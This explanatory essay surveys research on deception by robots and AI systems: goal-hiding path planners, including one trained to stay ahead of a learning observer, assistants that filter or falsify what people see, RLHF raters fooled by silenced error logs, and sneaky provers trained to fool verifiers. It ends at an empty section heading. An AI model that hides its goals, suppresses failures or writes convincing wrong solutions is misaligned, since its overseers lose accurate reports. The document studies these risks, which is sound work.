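A robot that always lies is as informative as one that never does, provided the observer knows which it is. People in the study had to find that out for themselves, though in principle they could do so quickly. Someone who starts by treating every lying rate as equally likely and then sees five decoys in a row should put the chance of a sixth at 6/7, or about 86%.

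A robot can also reveal nothing by going up the middle between its possible targets, which can take less travel than lying half the time. In the earlier example with two bottles, a robot that tossed a coin between the most convincing decoy and the legible detour would travel 43% further on average than one that reached directly. Going up the middle adds only 12%, and the watcher learns just as little until the hand turns.

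In this game, the extra effort of lying does not make lies rarer until it becomes very large. Suppose each lie lowers the robot's payoff by c. If the robot then lied less than half the time, the watcher could do better by believing it, so the equilibrium lying rate stays at one half. The watcher does respond, believing the movement with probability ½ + c/4. The robot stops lying only when c exceeds 2, the difference between winning and losing a round. A designer who makes deception somewhat harder may therefore not reduce it. This result depends on fully opposed interests, but parties whose interests partly overlap can sometimes keep communicating honestly.

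### Where a route gives the destination away

Asking an observer to guess at the halfway point is a convenient test, but an observer may be able to wait longer before guessing. Computer scientists who work on path planning (finding a route through a map) have asked how long a traveller can hide a destination. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one.

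They call a step of the route truthful if the real destination looks more probable from there than any other candidate, and deceptive if it does not. Their observer estimates these probabilities much as the watcher of the robot arm does, from the present position alone. An observer who can see the whole route always learns the destination eventually, because the convoy stops there. Every route therefore has a last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful.

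The map limits how late that point can come. Let a be the shortest distance from the start to the real destination, b the shortest distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two. Somewhere on the shortest route from the real destination to the decoy, the observer finds both equally probable. Call the distance from the real destination to that place β. The observer compares the distance still to go with the distance there was at the start, so the two places look equally probable when

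β − a = (c − β) − b

which gives

β = (a + c − b) / 2

With several decoys, the smallest β counts. No step closer to the real destination than that can be deceptive.

In the two-bottle example, a and b are both 5 and c is 6, so β is 3. The best last deceptive point is (0, 4), midway between the bottles. A hand that goes straight there and then turns travels 7 units, 40% more than a direct reach, and the observer can tell which bottle it is heading for over the last 3. If the real destination lies on the shortest route to the decoy, then b = a + c and β is zero, so the observer can't tell where the traveller is going until it stops. If the decoy lies on the shortest route to the real destination, β equals c, and the observer can identify the destination along the whole stretch beyond the decoy.

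The formula measures how close the traveller can get to its destination before the destination is revealed, rather than how long it stays hidden. A convoy that circled a decoy all day could keep its destination hidden without getting any closer to it. Masters and Sardina therefore rank routes by how much of the necessary distance the traveller has covered by the last deceptive point.

Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of route on 50 problems built from video-game maps, each with three added candidate destinations. The shortest routes had an average length of 215.9. Routes that went to a decoy first and then to the real destination averaged 375.2, or 74% more. The best method searched for the shortest route that contained no truthful step before the radius β. Its routes averaged 248.7, only 15% more than the shortest routes, and were deceptive everywhere that Masters and Sardina checked.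 An engineer who looks through logs for long detours could easily miss them. Halfway to the radius, 40% of the shortest routes also counted as deceptive, though they were not designed to mislead, so ambiguity alone is weak evidence of an intent to hide.

The long detour might also mislead a person for less time than the formula implies. When a convoy drives through a decoy without stopping, a person realises at once that it was heading somewhere else. The formula uses only position, so it continues to give the decoy a higher probability for some distance. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their observer is naive and would probably adapt after several encounters, but they defend the assumption for first or single encounters.

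### One planner for revealing and hiding

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) replaces the observer who sees everything with one who receives only sensor readings. Different actions can produce the same reading. For example, a sensor might show that a robot has picked up an ingredient but not which one. The observer tracks every situation that fits the readings so far, and the robot's planner tracks the same set while it looks for a plan.

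A plan that hides the goal must achieve it while leaving at least k candidate goals consistent with the observer's readings, while a plan that reveals the goal must leave at most j. Kulkarni and colleagues use one search procedure for both and change only the test for a finished plan and the score that guides the search. For hiding, the score adds the estimated distances to the true goal and to k − 1 decoys, which steers the search toward plans that approach all of them. For revealing, it subtracts the distance to the goals the observer should rule out, which steers the search away from them.

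They demonstrated both kinds of plan on a Fetch robot that had to add sugar to a cup, with salt as the other possibility. In the revealing plan, the robot asks the person to pass a container labelled as sugar, which also gets their attention. In the hiding plan, it asks the person to stir, which distracts them, and then takes sugar from an unlabelled container. The readings show only that the robot picked up and poured some ingredient, so both goals are still possible when the job is finished. Unlike a route, which always ends somewhere visible, this task may never reveal the robot's goal.

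Hiding took more steps than revealing. In block-stacking problems, the hiding plans produced an average of 9.3 readings and the revealing plans 6.9, because the hiding plans included what Kulkarni and colleagues call "time-wasting" actions. For 3 of the 15 problems, their planner found no revealing plan that was clear enough.

Their method always produces the same plan for the same problem, so an observer with access to the planner could run it for each candidate goal and see which one produces the observed readings. To counter this, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores. The robot in the bottle game tosses a coin for the same reason.

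### Good reasons to hide a goal

Much of this research is about privacy, and the people it would protect often have a right to it. A company may want a cooking robot to keep a recipe secret. Kulkarni and colleagues also mention an attack in which an eavesdropper works out a password from the timing of keystrokes. A vehicle that carries cash should not let robbers work out where it is going, though its dispatcher needs to know. A safety rule requiring every machine to be readable by everyone would also help the robbers. It seems more sensible to ask who is entitled to know an agent's goal, and to judge a hidden goal by whether the agent hides it from those people.

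*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning that try to hide which reward function they follow. In the ambiguity method, the agent considers only actions that bring it closer to its real goal and picks the one that leaves an observer most uncertain. It stops considering a decoy once its behaviour has made that decoy implausible. A second method mixes honest behaviour with behaviour that looks irrational.

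Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 69 people who knew that the agent might be deceiving them. Even so, they identified the true destination less reliably than they did with an honest agent. The destination became clearer as they saw more of the path, as it would with an honest agent. The second method hid the goal better than the first but earned the agent less of its real reward.

### An observer that retrains after every journey

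A warning says that deception is possible, whereas a record of past journeys can show what form it takes. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, built an observer that learns from such a record. It is a neural network that reads a sequence of positions and assigns a probability to each of five candidate goals. Cao and colleagues first trained it on honest, shortest-path journeys. Then it faced a deceptive agent for 400 episodes. In each episode it saw roughly the first half of the journey, between 40% and 60%, and made its prediction. Afterwards it received the whole path and the true goal, and one training step adjusted it to make

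−log P(true goal | path)

smaller, in other words to give the true goal a higher probability next time.

The agent, for its part, received the observer's prediction after each episode. Its training rewarded it for reaching the goal and added a bonus proportional to

1 − P(true goal | part of the path seen)

A further term pushed the observer's prediction towards an even spread over the five goals. An agent that only reacts in this way always lags behind the observer, because it trains against the version it has just met but then faces an improved one. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second level of training and called the result Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP). Every two episodes, DeMP also adjusts the parameters from which its updates start, so that the next few updates will produce a policy that deceives the newer observer.

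They compared DeMP with an honest agent, Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method, a later related method called DEAM, and a "naive" agent that made only the episode-by-episode updates. On maps of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, over 100 repetitions, DeMP kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower throughout than any other agent did. The ambiguity method did fairly well at first, but it kept to much the same route, which the observer learned. By the last episode, the observer recognised every other agent's goal early in the journey. DeMP kept changing its routes, which were slightly longer than the other agents' routes.

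Their explanation is that DeMP anticipates how the observer will learn. They offer a proof, but their experiments used a simplified update that omits some terms of the full calculation. Better evidence is that the advantage over the naive agent nearly vanished when they applied the second level after every episode, so looking several episodes ahead does seem to help.

The observer in this contest trained only on the latest journey each time, in a single step, while the agent saw the observer's full list of probabilities. An observer that kept its whole record, or hid its predictions, might have done better. The results therefore show that an agent can stay ahead of this particular learner, but not whether it could beat a stronger one.

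In a second test, Cao and colleagues had pirates chase the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer rated most probable. As the observer's experience grew from 50 to 200 to 400 episodes, the pirates caught every kind of agent more often. The capture rate for DeMP, the best deceiver, rose most slowly and stayed lowest.

Some new work still assumes an observer who neither learns nor interferes. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) lets an agent change the kind and amount of deception at every step without any training, but its observer simply expects the agent to take the best route. It has not yet been shown that such an agent can keep deceiving an observer who studies how its behaviour varies.

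### A defender who expects to be deceived

An observer may not need to identify the goal if it can prepare for more than one. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who moves through a network towards one of two targets. At each step, a defender commits resources to one target and cannot move them later. The longer the step takes, the more resources the defender can commit. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at the real target on arrival, and the defender wants the opposite. Both sides know that deception is possible, and each plans for the other's best response.

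If the defender knew the target, all the resources would go there, and the total would equal the attacker's shortest distance to it. Rostobaya and colleagues found a simple rule that does nearly as well without that knowledge. The defender takes the target that seemed likelier at the start and backs it with probability

new progress towards the likelier target / length of the step

and otherwise backs the other one. Progress is "new" only if the attacker has come closer to the likelier target than ever before, so walking back and forth does not count. On any route that ends at the likelier target, the new progress adds up to the original distance. On average the defender has then committed exactly as much there as if the target had been known all along. An attacker bound for that target gains nothing from a detour.

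An attacker with the less likely target can still gain something. The two-bottle layout shows how much, if the "attacker" can move in any direction and each unit of distance it travels gives the defender one unit of resources. If both targets are equally likely, the defender can choose to track either one, say the right-hand one. An attacker bound for the left-hand target then does best to go up the middle to about (0, 2.3) before turning, and meets 4.2 units of resources on average instead of 5. Averaged over both targets, the defender gets 4.6 units to the correct target. A defender who ignored the attacker's movements and split everything evenly would get only 2.5 units there against a direct approach.

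Watching helps the defender a great deal in this game but doesn't help the observer in the guessing game, although the deceiver plays as well as possible in both. The defender keeps committing resources after the attacker turns, while the attacker has to spend time on the rest of the trip. The person guessing at bottles has to decide everything before the turn. In equilibrium, Rostobaya and colleagues' attacker chooses randomly between shortest and longer routes, so the defender has no fixed habit to exploit. They report that strategies from their game outperform earlier methods in which only the deceiver plans ahead.

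### What the observer gains by adapting

A watcher who adapts can go from always wrong to always right against a robot that always moves as if heading for the decoy. If the robot adapts too, the watcher is right half the time. This is better than being reliably fooled, but the robot's movement no longer gives any evidence of its goal. An engineer who finds that watchers have stopped falling for decoys therefore cannot conclude that they can read the robot.

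Adapting also requires the observer to find out the truth after each encounter. The people in the seventh study saw the end of every video, and Cao and colleagues' network received the true goal. The person who stirred might never learn whether the robot had poured sugar or salt, and in that case could not estimate how often the robot's movements are misleading.

An observer may learn the truth too late to use it. If a hand's destination stays ambiguous as far as (0, 4), the observer has only the last 3 of the path's 7 units in which to respond, which doesn't help someone who needs longer to get clear. Learning from a deception doesn't help either if the first one does the damage, and in the first round of the study the decoy fooled everyone. An average lying rate can also mislead. If an agent is honest in nine unimportant rounds and lies in the tenth because much more is at stake, the figure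 of 0.53 bits misrepresents how much its behaviour reveals when the stakes are high.

A designer can try to make an agent reveal its goal sooner by changing the environment. Masters and Sardina describe work by Keren, Gal and Karpas on arranging an environment so that routes to different goals separate early. The designer tries to reduce the maximum distance an agent can travel without revealing its goal. This works well for agents that take efficient routes to their real goals. Masters and Sardina point out that it can also help a deceiver, because a route towards a decoy also becomes unmistakable sooner.

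## Assistants that share a person's goal and still mislead

In the bottle-guessing game, the robot wins whatever the watcher loses, so it has a reason to mislead. Engineers could remove that reason by building machines that share people's goals, but such machines can still mislead, because sometimes the best way to help a person is to control what that person sees. And people who try to teach a machine its goal by rating its work may teach it to look good instead.

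### One reward for two players

An assistance game is a model of a person and a machine that share a single reward. The person knows what the reward depends on, and the machine has to find out. In the notation, the reward R has a parameter θ that only the person observes, for example whether they prefer tea or coffee. Both players try to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴬ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Designers don't have to program the assistant to ask questions, because asking is worthwhile whenever the answer would raise the shared reward.

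Early work on assistance games assumed that both players could see everything. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In their version, each player sees only part of the world, and the assistant's actions can affect what the person sees. They ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goal exactly would ever choose to show the person less.

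Under the paper's definition, an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second by discarding or scrambling information, but not the reverse. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy because anyone with the sharp one could blur it.

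A classic theorem holds that when a person decides alone, extra information never makes the best available decision worse, because the person can ignore it. That does not mean a helpful assistant will never interfere with the information a person receives.

### A list with versions missing

A programmer wants to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on a graphics card, and asks for a list of available versions. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some work with the programmer's other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can only remove versions from the list. Both receive a reward of 1 if the programmer installs an available version that works, and 0 otherwise.

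Suppose four versions are available, at least one of them works, and all 15 possible combinations of working versions are equally likely. Any given version works in 8 of the 15, so a programmer who sees the full list succeeds 53% of the time. If the assistant removes the versions that don't work, the programmer can pick any that remain and always succeed. Emmons and colleagues show that every optimal pair of strategies in this game requires the assistant to interfere.

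A programmer who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because it shows which versions work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, where the person interprets each observation knowing the assistant's policy. By that standard, removing the incompatible versions isn't interference. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal solution without policy-level interference. They also avoid the word "deception", because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still hold well-calibrated beliefs.

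A programmer who does not know the policy will also install a working version, but will wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. The model does not penalize this mistake because the game ends with the installation. In real life, the programmer might tell a colleague with a different computer that the version they need is unavailable.

The assistant interferes here only because it has private information and no other way to share it. If it knows nothing that the person doesn't, there is always an optimal solution without interfering actions. The same holds if it can send the person messages without limit or penalty, because it could name the versions that work. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication removes the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. AI assistants already search the web and summarize pages that users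 never see.

### A false choice that reveals a preference

The assistant may also interfere because the person knows something that it needs to learn. In another of their examples, a woman must choose between two machines on a computer cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the ordinary processor. The assistant knows neither preference. Her choice today is worth at most 1 point, but later the assistant must choose a machine for her, and getting the type right will be worth 10.

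Suppose both of today's machines have ordinary processors. If the assistant shows them as they are, she picks her favourite make and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters later, so it guesses and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it falsely presents one of them as a graphics machine, it learns from her choice which type she prefers. She gets her favourite make only half the time, but the later choice earns the full 10, for an average total of 10.5.

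This counts as interference at both levels rather than helpful filtering, even when she knows the assistant's policy. Letting the assistant send her messages does not remove the incentive to interfere, but letting her tell the assistant what she prefers does. The incentive also disappears if she plays optimally, for instance by choosing the first machine to signal that she likes graphics processors, even when neither machine has one. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on a code that overrides her actual preference between the machines. Asking her would be simpler, though the questions could become a nuisance if the assistant has hundreds of decisions to make.

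### Mistakes that a summary prevents

Human error can make interference worthwhile even if neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues model error by assuming that the person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). With a high β, the person nearly always picks the better option, and with a β of zero, they choose at random.

Suppose the person has to run a command with one of two settings. One setting is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which tells the person which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary that identifies only the better one. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. If β is 1, the results are

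manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

The person picks the wrong setting about 13% of the time with the manual, nearly always when the difference is only 1, and about 2% of the time with the summary. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include its length. In this model people are careless when little is at stake, and they can tell when that is the case only from the manual. The gain from withholding it is under 2%. Someone who chooses almost at random does better with the manual.

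A simulated shopping game shows how the incentives trade off. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees only the first quality, while the assistant sees the second for some or all of the products and can hide products. Hiding a product with a poor second quality helps, but the hidden product may have an excellent first quality.

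If the assistant sees the second quality of all five products and the person always picks the best first quality on display, hiding nothing gives an average value of 1.33. Hiding two or three products raises the average to 1.42, and hiding four, which leaves the person no choice, brings it back to 1.33. If the two could pool what they know, the average would be 1.48, so hiding two or three products achieves a little over half the gain from open communication.

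In simulations by Emmons and colleagues, an assistant with no private information had no reason to hide anything, but it had more reason to do so as its private information grew. When the person chose nearly at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product. Emmons and colleagues did not test any of these predictions on people.

### Ratings that reward appearances

An assistant that really maximised the shared reward would often reveal bad news, including its own failures. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant's software installation succeeds half the time, but logging is switched off. An experiment run afterwards earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and earns nothing. If the assistant switches logging on, the person can run the experiment only when the installation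 has worked, and earns 0.5 on average.

Developers cannot write the right goal into a language model directly, so they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict which attempt they prefer, and training then favours behaviour with a high predicted reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the people comparing attempts see only part of what the system did.

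A rater who sees only part of an attempt has to rate what they imagine happened. Let G be the true value of an attempt and G_obs the value the rater expects after seeing the evidence. A reward model trained as if raters see everything will learn G_obs. Training then maximises the average of G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs, instead of J, the average of G.

An attempt can look better or worse than it is, so they define two errors:

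overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

They then compare the average errors under a policy with those under a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the reference policy, raters overestimate it more (higher average E⁺) and it looks better overall (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less (lower average E⁻) but its real performance is worse (lower J). Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a student who spends all of an hour-long meeting proving to an adviser how much work they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

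Their main theorem applies when the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose one policy looks best but isn't truly best, and another is truly best but doesn't look best. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that for any policy

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so the left-hand side is larger. The right-hand side must be larger too, which means that either overestimation has increased or underestimation has decreased. This argument holds even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It assumes that the reward model has unlimited comparisons to learn from, and that raters choose between attempts by the same kind of exponential rule as the person with the two settings.

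### Hiding a failed installation

Both of the theorem's outcomes appear in a small example about installing software. An assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages. The person dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts another point. The totals are 1 for stopping, 11 for a success, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one.

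A log that doesn't mention CUDA is ambiguous, because the assistant either stopped or hid a failure. If h is the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure, the silent log looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h

The table shows two combinations of h and the chance that the installation works.

| | Stop | Install with an open log | Install with errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works half the time, h = 0.5: true value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
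| The same case: value to the rater | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Works one time in ten, h = 0.9: true value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| The same case: value to the rater | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects hiding errors, which looks worth 4.5 but is worth 3, an example of deceptive inflation. A successful installation looks the same whether or not errors are hidden, but a failed one appears to be worth −2 instead of −4 when the log is silent. Hiding errors looks better than open logging whenever h is below 5/6, so a rater has to be very suspicious to prevent it.

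In the second case the rater is that suspicious, and now the assistant would do best to stop. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater takes as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore selects an installation with an open log, even though it will probably fail, because the log at least shows that the assistant isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and the assistant scores 3.5 points less than if it had stopped. When the installation has some chance of working, but less than one in three, no level of suspicion leads training to select stopping, the right choice. Hiding errors always looks better to the rater than stopping, since it leaves the same silent log if the installation fails and a visible success if it works.

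In a companion example, a second package installs silently when all goes well. If raters tend to assume that silence means success, the assistant learns to skip the installation. Otherwise, it learns to produce a long report that they would rather not read. Installing the package with the normal log is best, but training never selects that behavior.

Lang and colleagues checked the examples by training small reward models on a simulated rater's choices, and the learned behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. When they then gave the training procedure information about what the rater could see and believed, it produced the truly best behaviour in three of four test cases. It failed in the first case in the table, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors. The training procedure can't infer from the ratings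 how the person values these two possibilities, so a reward model could give a large reward to the assistant that was prepared to hide errors and still fit every rating.

The correction also requires an accurate model of what the raters believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in that model cause only small errors in the inferred goal, provided the ratings contain enough information to identify the goal. Even writing down such a model would be difficult for a real task, because people do not form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Tests in which language models learn to convince a human checker provide more direct evidence of what real raters miss.

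### How much a slightly biased adviser can tell

An assistant trained on ratings may end up with interests close but not identical to the person's. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a well-informed adviser can communicate in that position. Economists call the model cheap talk because the adviser's messages cost nothing to send, commit nobody to anything and can't be checked.

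Suppose an assistant knows how well a job went, measured by a number t between 0 and 1. The person doesn't know t and considers every value equally likely. The assistant sends a message, and the person then chooses how much to rely on the work, a number y. The person wants y to equal t and loses (y − t)². The assistant wants slightly more reliance than the work deserves and loses (y − t − b)², where b is the assistant's bias, which the person knows.

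Complete honesty is not stable. If the person believed every report, the assistant would report t + b and get exactly the reliance it wanted. An economics lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention more than the president does. The adviser hides that preference and describes the conflict as very serious. At the other extreme, the person can ignore the assistant altogether, which leaves the assistant no reason to prefer one report over another. This "babbling" outcome is always an equilibrium.

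Between these extremes the assistant can send rough messages such as "poor", "fair" and "good", each covering a range of values. The person responds to each message with the middle of its range. At the boundary between two ranges, the assistant must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would shift the boundary in its own favour. If the boundaries are t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, this means that

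½ × [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ] = tᵢ + b

which simplifies to

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. All the ranges must fit between 0 and 1, so N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. If the bias is 0.05, three messages fit, with boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15, but four do not. The word "good" then covers more than half of the scale, because the person has to allow for the assistant's habit of overstating.

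| Bias | Most messages possible | Reduction in the person's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which says nothing | none |

Communication stops while the assistant and the person still agree on much. With a bias of 0.25, both want the person to rely on good work more than on bad work, yet the assistant can't credibly convey even whether the job went well or badly. The person allows for the bias, so on average the assistant gets no extra reliance, and it suffers from the lost information as much as the person does. The assistant would do better if it could commit to honest reports.

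The raters in the installation example fare worse than the person in this model, who knows the assistant's bias and so doesn't overestimate its work on average. Training can exploit the raters because their beliefs about silent logs stay fixed while the assistant's behaviour changes. Lang and colleagues note that if a rater knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, true and apparent performance would be equal. Real users are probably somewhere in between, aware that an AI system may overstate its success but unsure by how much.

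The limits in the table also depend on how the two sides communicate. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that for almost every bias, a small chance of messages getting garbled can leave both sides better off. The paper describes an earlier example by Roger Myerson in which the only messenger is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the sender had nothing to report or the pigeon got lost. This doubt makes the sender willing to use the pigeon honestly, whereas with a reliable messenger the two could not have communicated at all.

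A system designer can more easily change how much the assistant can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot falsify it. An assistant's own summary of its work is close to cheap talk. A log that it cannot edit is closer to disclosure, though the installation example shows how much an assistant can gain by withholding an error message.

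### Misleading someone for their own good

An assistant might also tell a person something false because it expects the person to benefit. For example, it might tell a user who always finishes late that a report is due on Thursday when the real deadline is Friday. The software that helps a robot explain itself could produce such lies. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats an explanation as a set of changes to the person's picture of the robot and its task. To explain a plan honestly, the robot searches for changes that bring this picture closer to the truth. To lie, it runs the same search but allows any change. Lying may therefore take more computation than telling the truth, because there are many more changes to search through. A designer could narrow the search by allowing only changes that remove facts, which produces lies by omission. If a lie has to include new possibilities,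 a language model could help supply them.

Whether the Thursday deadline counts as a lie depends on the definition. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement that a speaker selects and optimises for its own benefit. By that definition the assistant isn't lying, since it chose the false date to help the user. The paper defines an honest AI system more strictly, as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, whatever its motive. This seems the better standard for a safety rule, since outsiders can check a statement more easily than a motive. But a system that meets this standard could still shorten the programmer's list, because every version left on it is available.

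A more useful question may be whether the assistant's behaviour would still work if the person knew about it. The shortened list and the short summary would work just as well. The woman choosing a machine would still have reason to go along with the false label, because the assistant's later choice matters ten times as much to her. The false deadline would stop working, since the user would treat every Thursday as a Friday and might then miss a real Thursday deadline. Hiding installation errors would no longer earn high ratings. An assistant that shares the person's goal can often disclose what it is doing with little loss, unlike one that depends on the person's mistake.

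Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they have interfered with what the users see, and let users override the interference. The disclosure has to be true, but a user can't tell from a shortened list of software versions whether the assistant removed the ones that don't work or the ones that someone paid it to hide. A programmer who can call up the full list can check by installing a few of the hidden versions to see whether they fail.

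## Language models trained to convince a checker

The programmer who installs a few of the hidden versions can catch a dishonest list without being able to write a better one. Checking a solution to a problem is also often easier than finding it, and developers of language models hope to use this advantage. A person or a weaker model could oversee a system that solves problems neither of them could solve, provided the system writes its solutions so that mistakes are easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write this way. They also trained the same model to write wrong solutions that looked right.

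Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check. The reader of a solution infers whether the answer is correct, rather than inferring a goal as someone watching a robot arm does.

### Correct answers that are hard to check

The experiments used word problems from grade-school mathematics. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. Kirchner and colleagues started with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, already trained on human-written mathematics, and at first rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

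OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that contractors given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. The training had not rewarded the model for confusing the contractors or for being clear.

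### One model in two roles

To make the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

The prover receives a helpful or sneaky role along with each problem. In either role, it earns the most reward when the verifier scores its solution highly, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The same network plays both roles, and only the prompt differs. Under the sneaky prompt, the model must include a subtle flaw and not point it out.

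Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above the average earns the following reward:

| | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role | +V′ | −V′ |
| Sneaky role | −V′ | +V′ |

Any other solution earns −1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the first two have V′ values of 1.5 and 0.5. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, they earn 1.5 and −0.5, and the last two earn −1 each. A correct solution that scores below the average can therefore earn less than a wrong one that scores slightly above it.

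Despite looking like a mistake, the reward in the table worked better than an alternative that always put correctness first in the helpful role and incorrectness first in the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that, under the alternative, the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the solutions. They trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the reward in the table, it was almost always right by the end of the first round of training but did little better than chance in the last. With the alternative, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

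The table's rows differ only in their signs, which makes them the text version of the robot's two objectives. The robot's engineers had to write its observer model by hand, but the prover learns one from the scores and can use it in either role.

### What the verifier gains from facing both

Training proceeds in rounds, and the verifier goes first. It reads pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and learns to make

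log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

as large as possible. V is its score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the first solution is the correct one. The prover then trains against this verifier until its sneaky solutions score as highly as its correct helpful ones. Those solutions join the training data for the next verifier, so the trick that worked in one round stops working in the next. Both networks restart from their original weights each time, and only the collection of solutions grows more varied.

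A verifier trained only on a helpful prover's solutions would see honest mistakes but never one designed to fool it. If it were trained only on successful sneaky solutions, it could get a perfect record by rejecting everything. To avoid both problems, Kirchner and colleagues require completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They prove that both hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. No real network meets this assumption, so experiments are needed to show whether the game works in practice.

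One test trained new provers solely to fool the verifiers from each round. These attackers generally needed more training to beat verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute were easier to beat, and two of the three kinds of attack kept working on them until round 4.

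A verifier as large as the prover did not become any more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poorly chosen training settings might also explain the result. If they are right, a developer who checks a model with a copy of itself gives the model being checked an unusually accurate observer model.

The researchers also tried dropping the roles and rewarding the prover only for high scores, much as in ordinary training on ratings. The verifiers still became somewhat more robust, but a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

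### What happened when people did the checking

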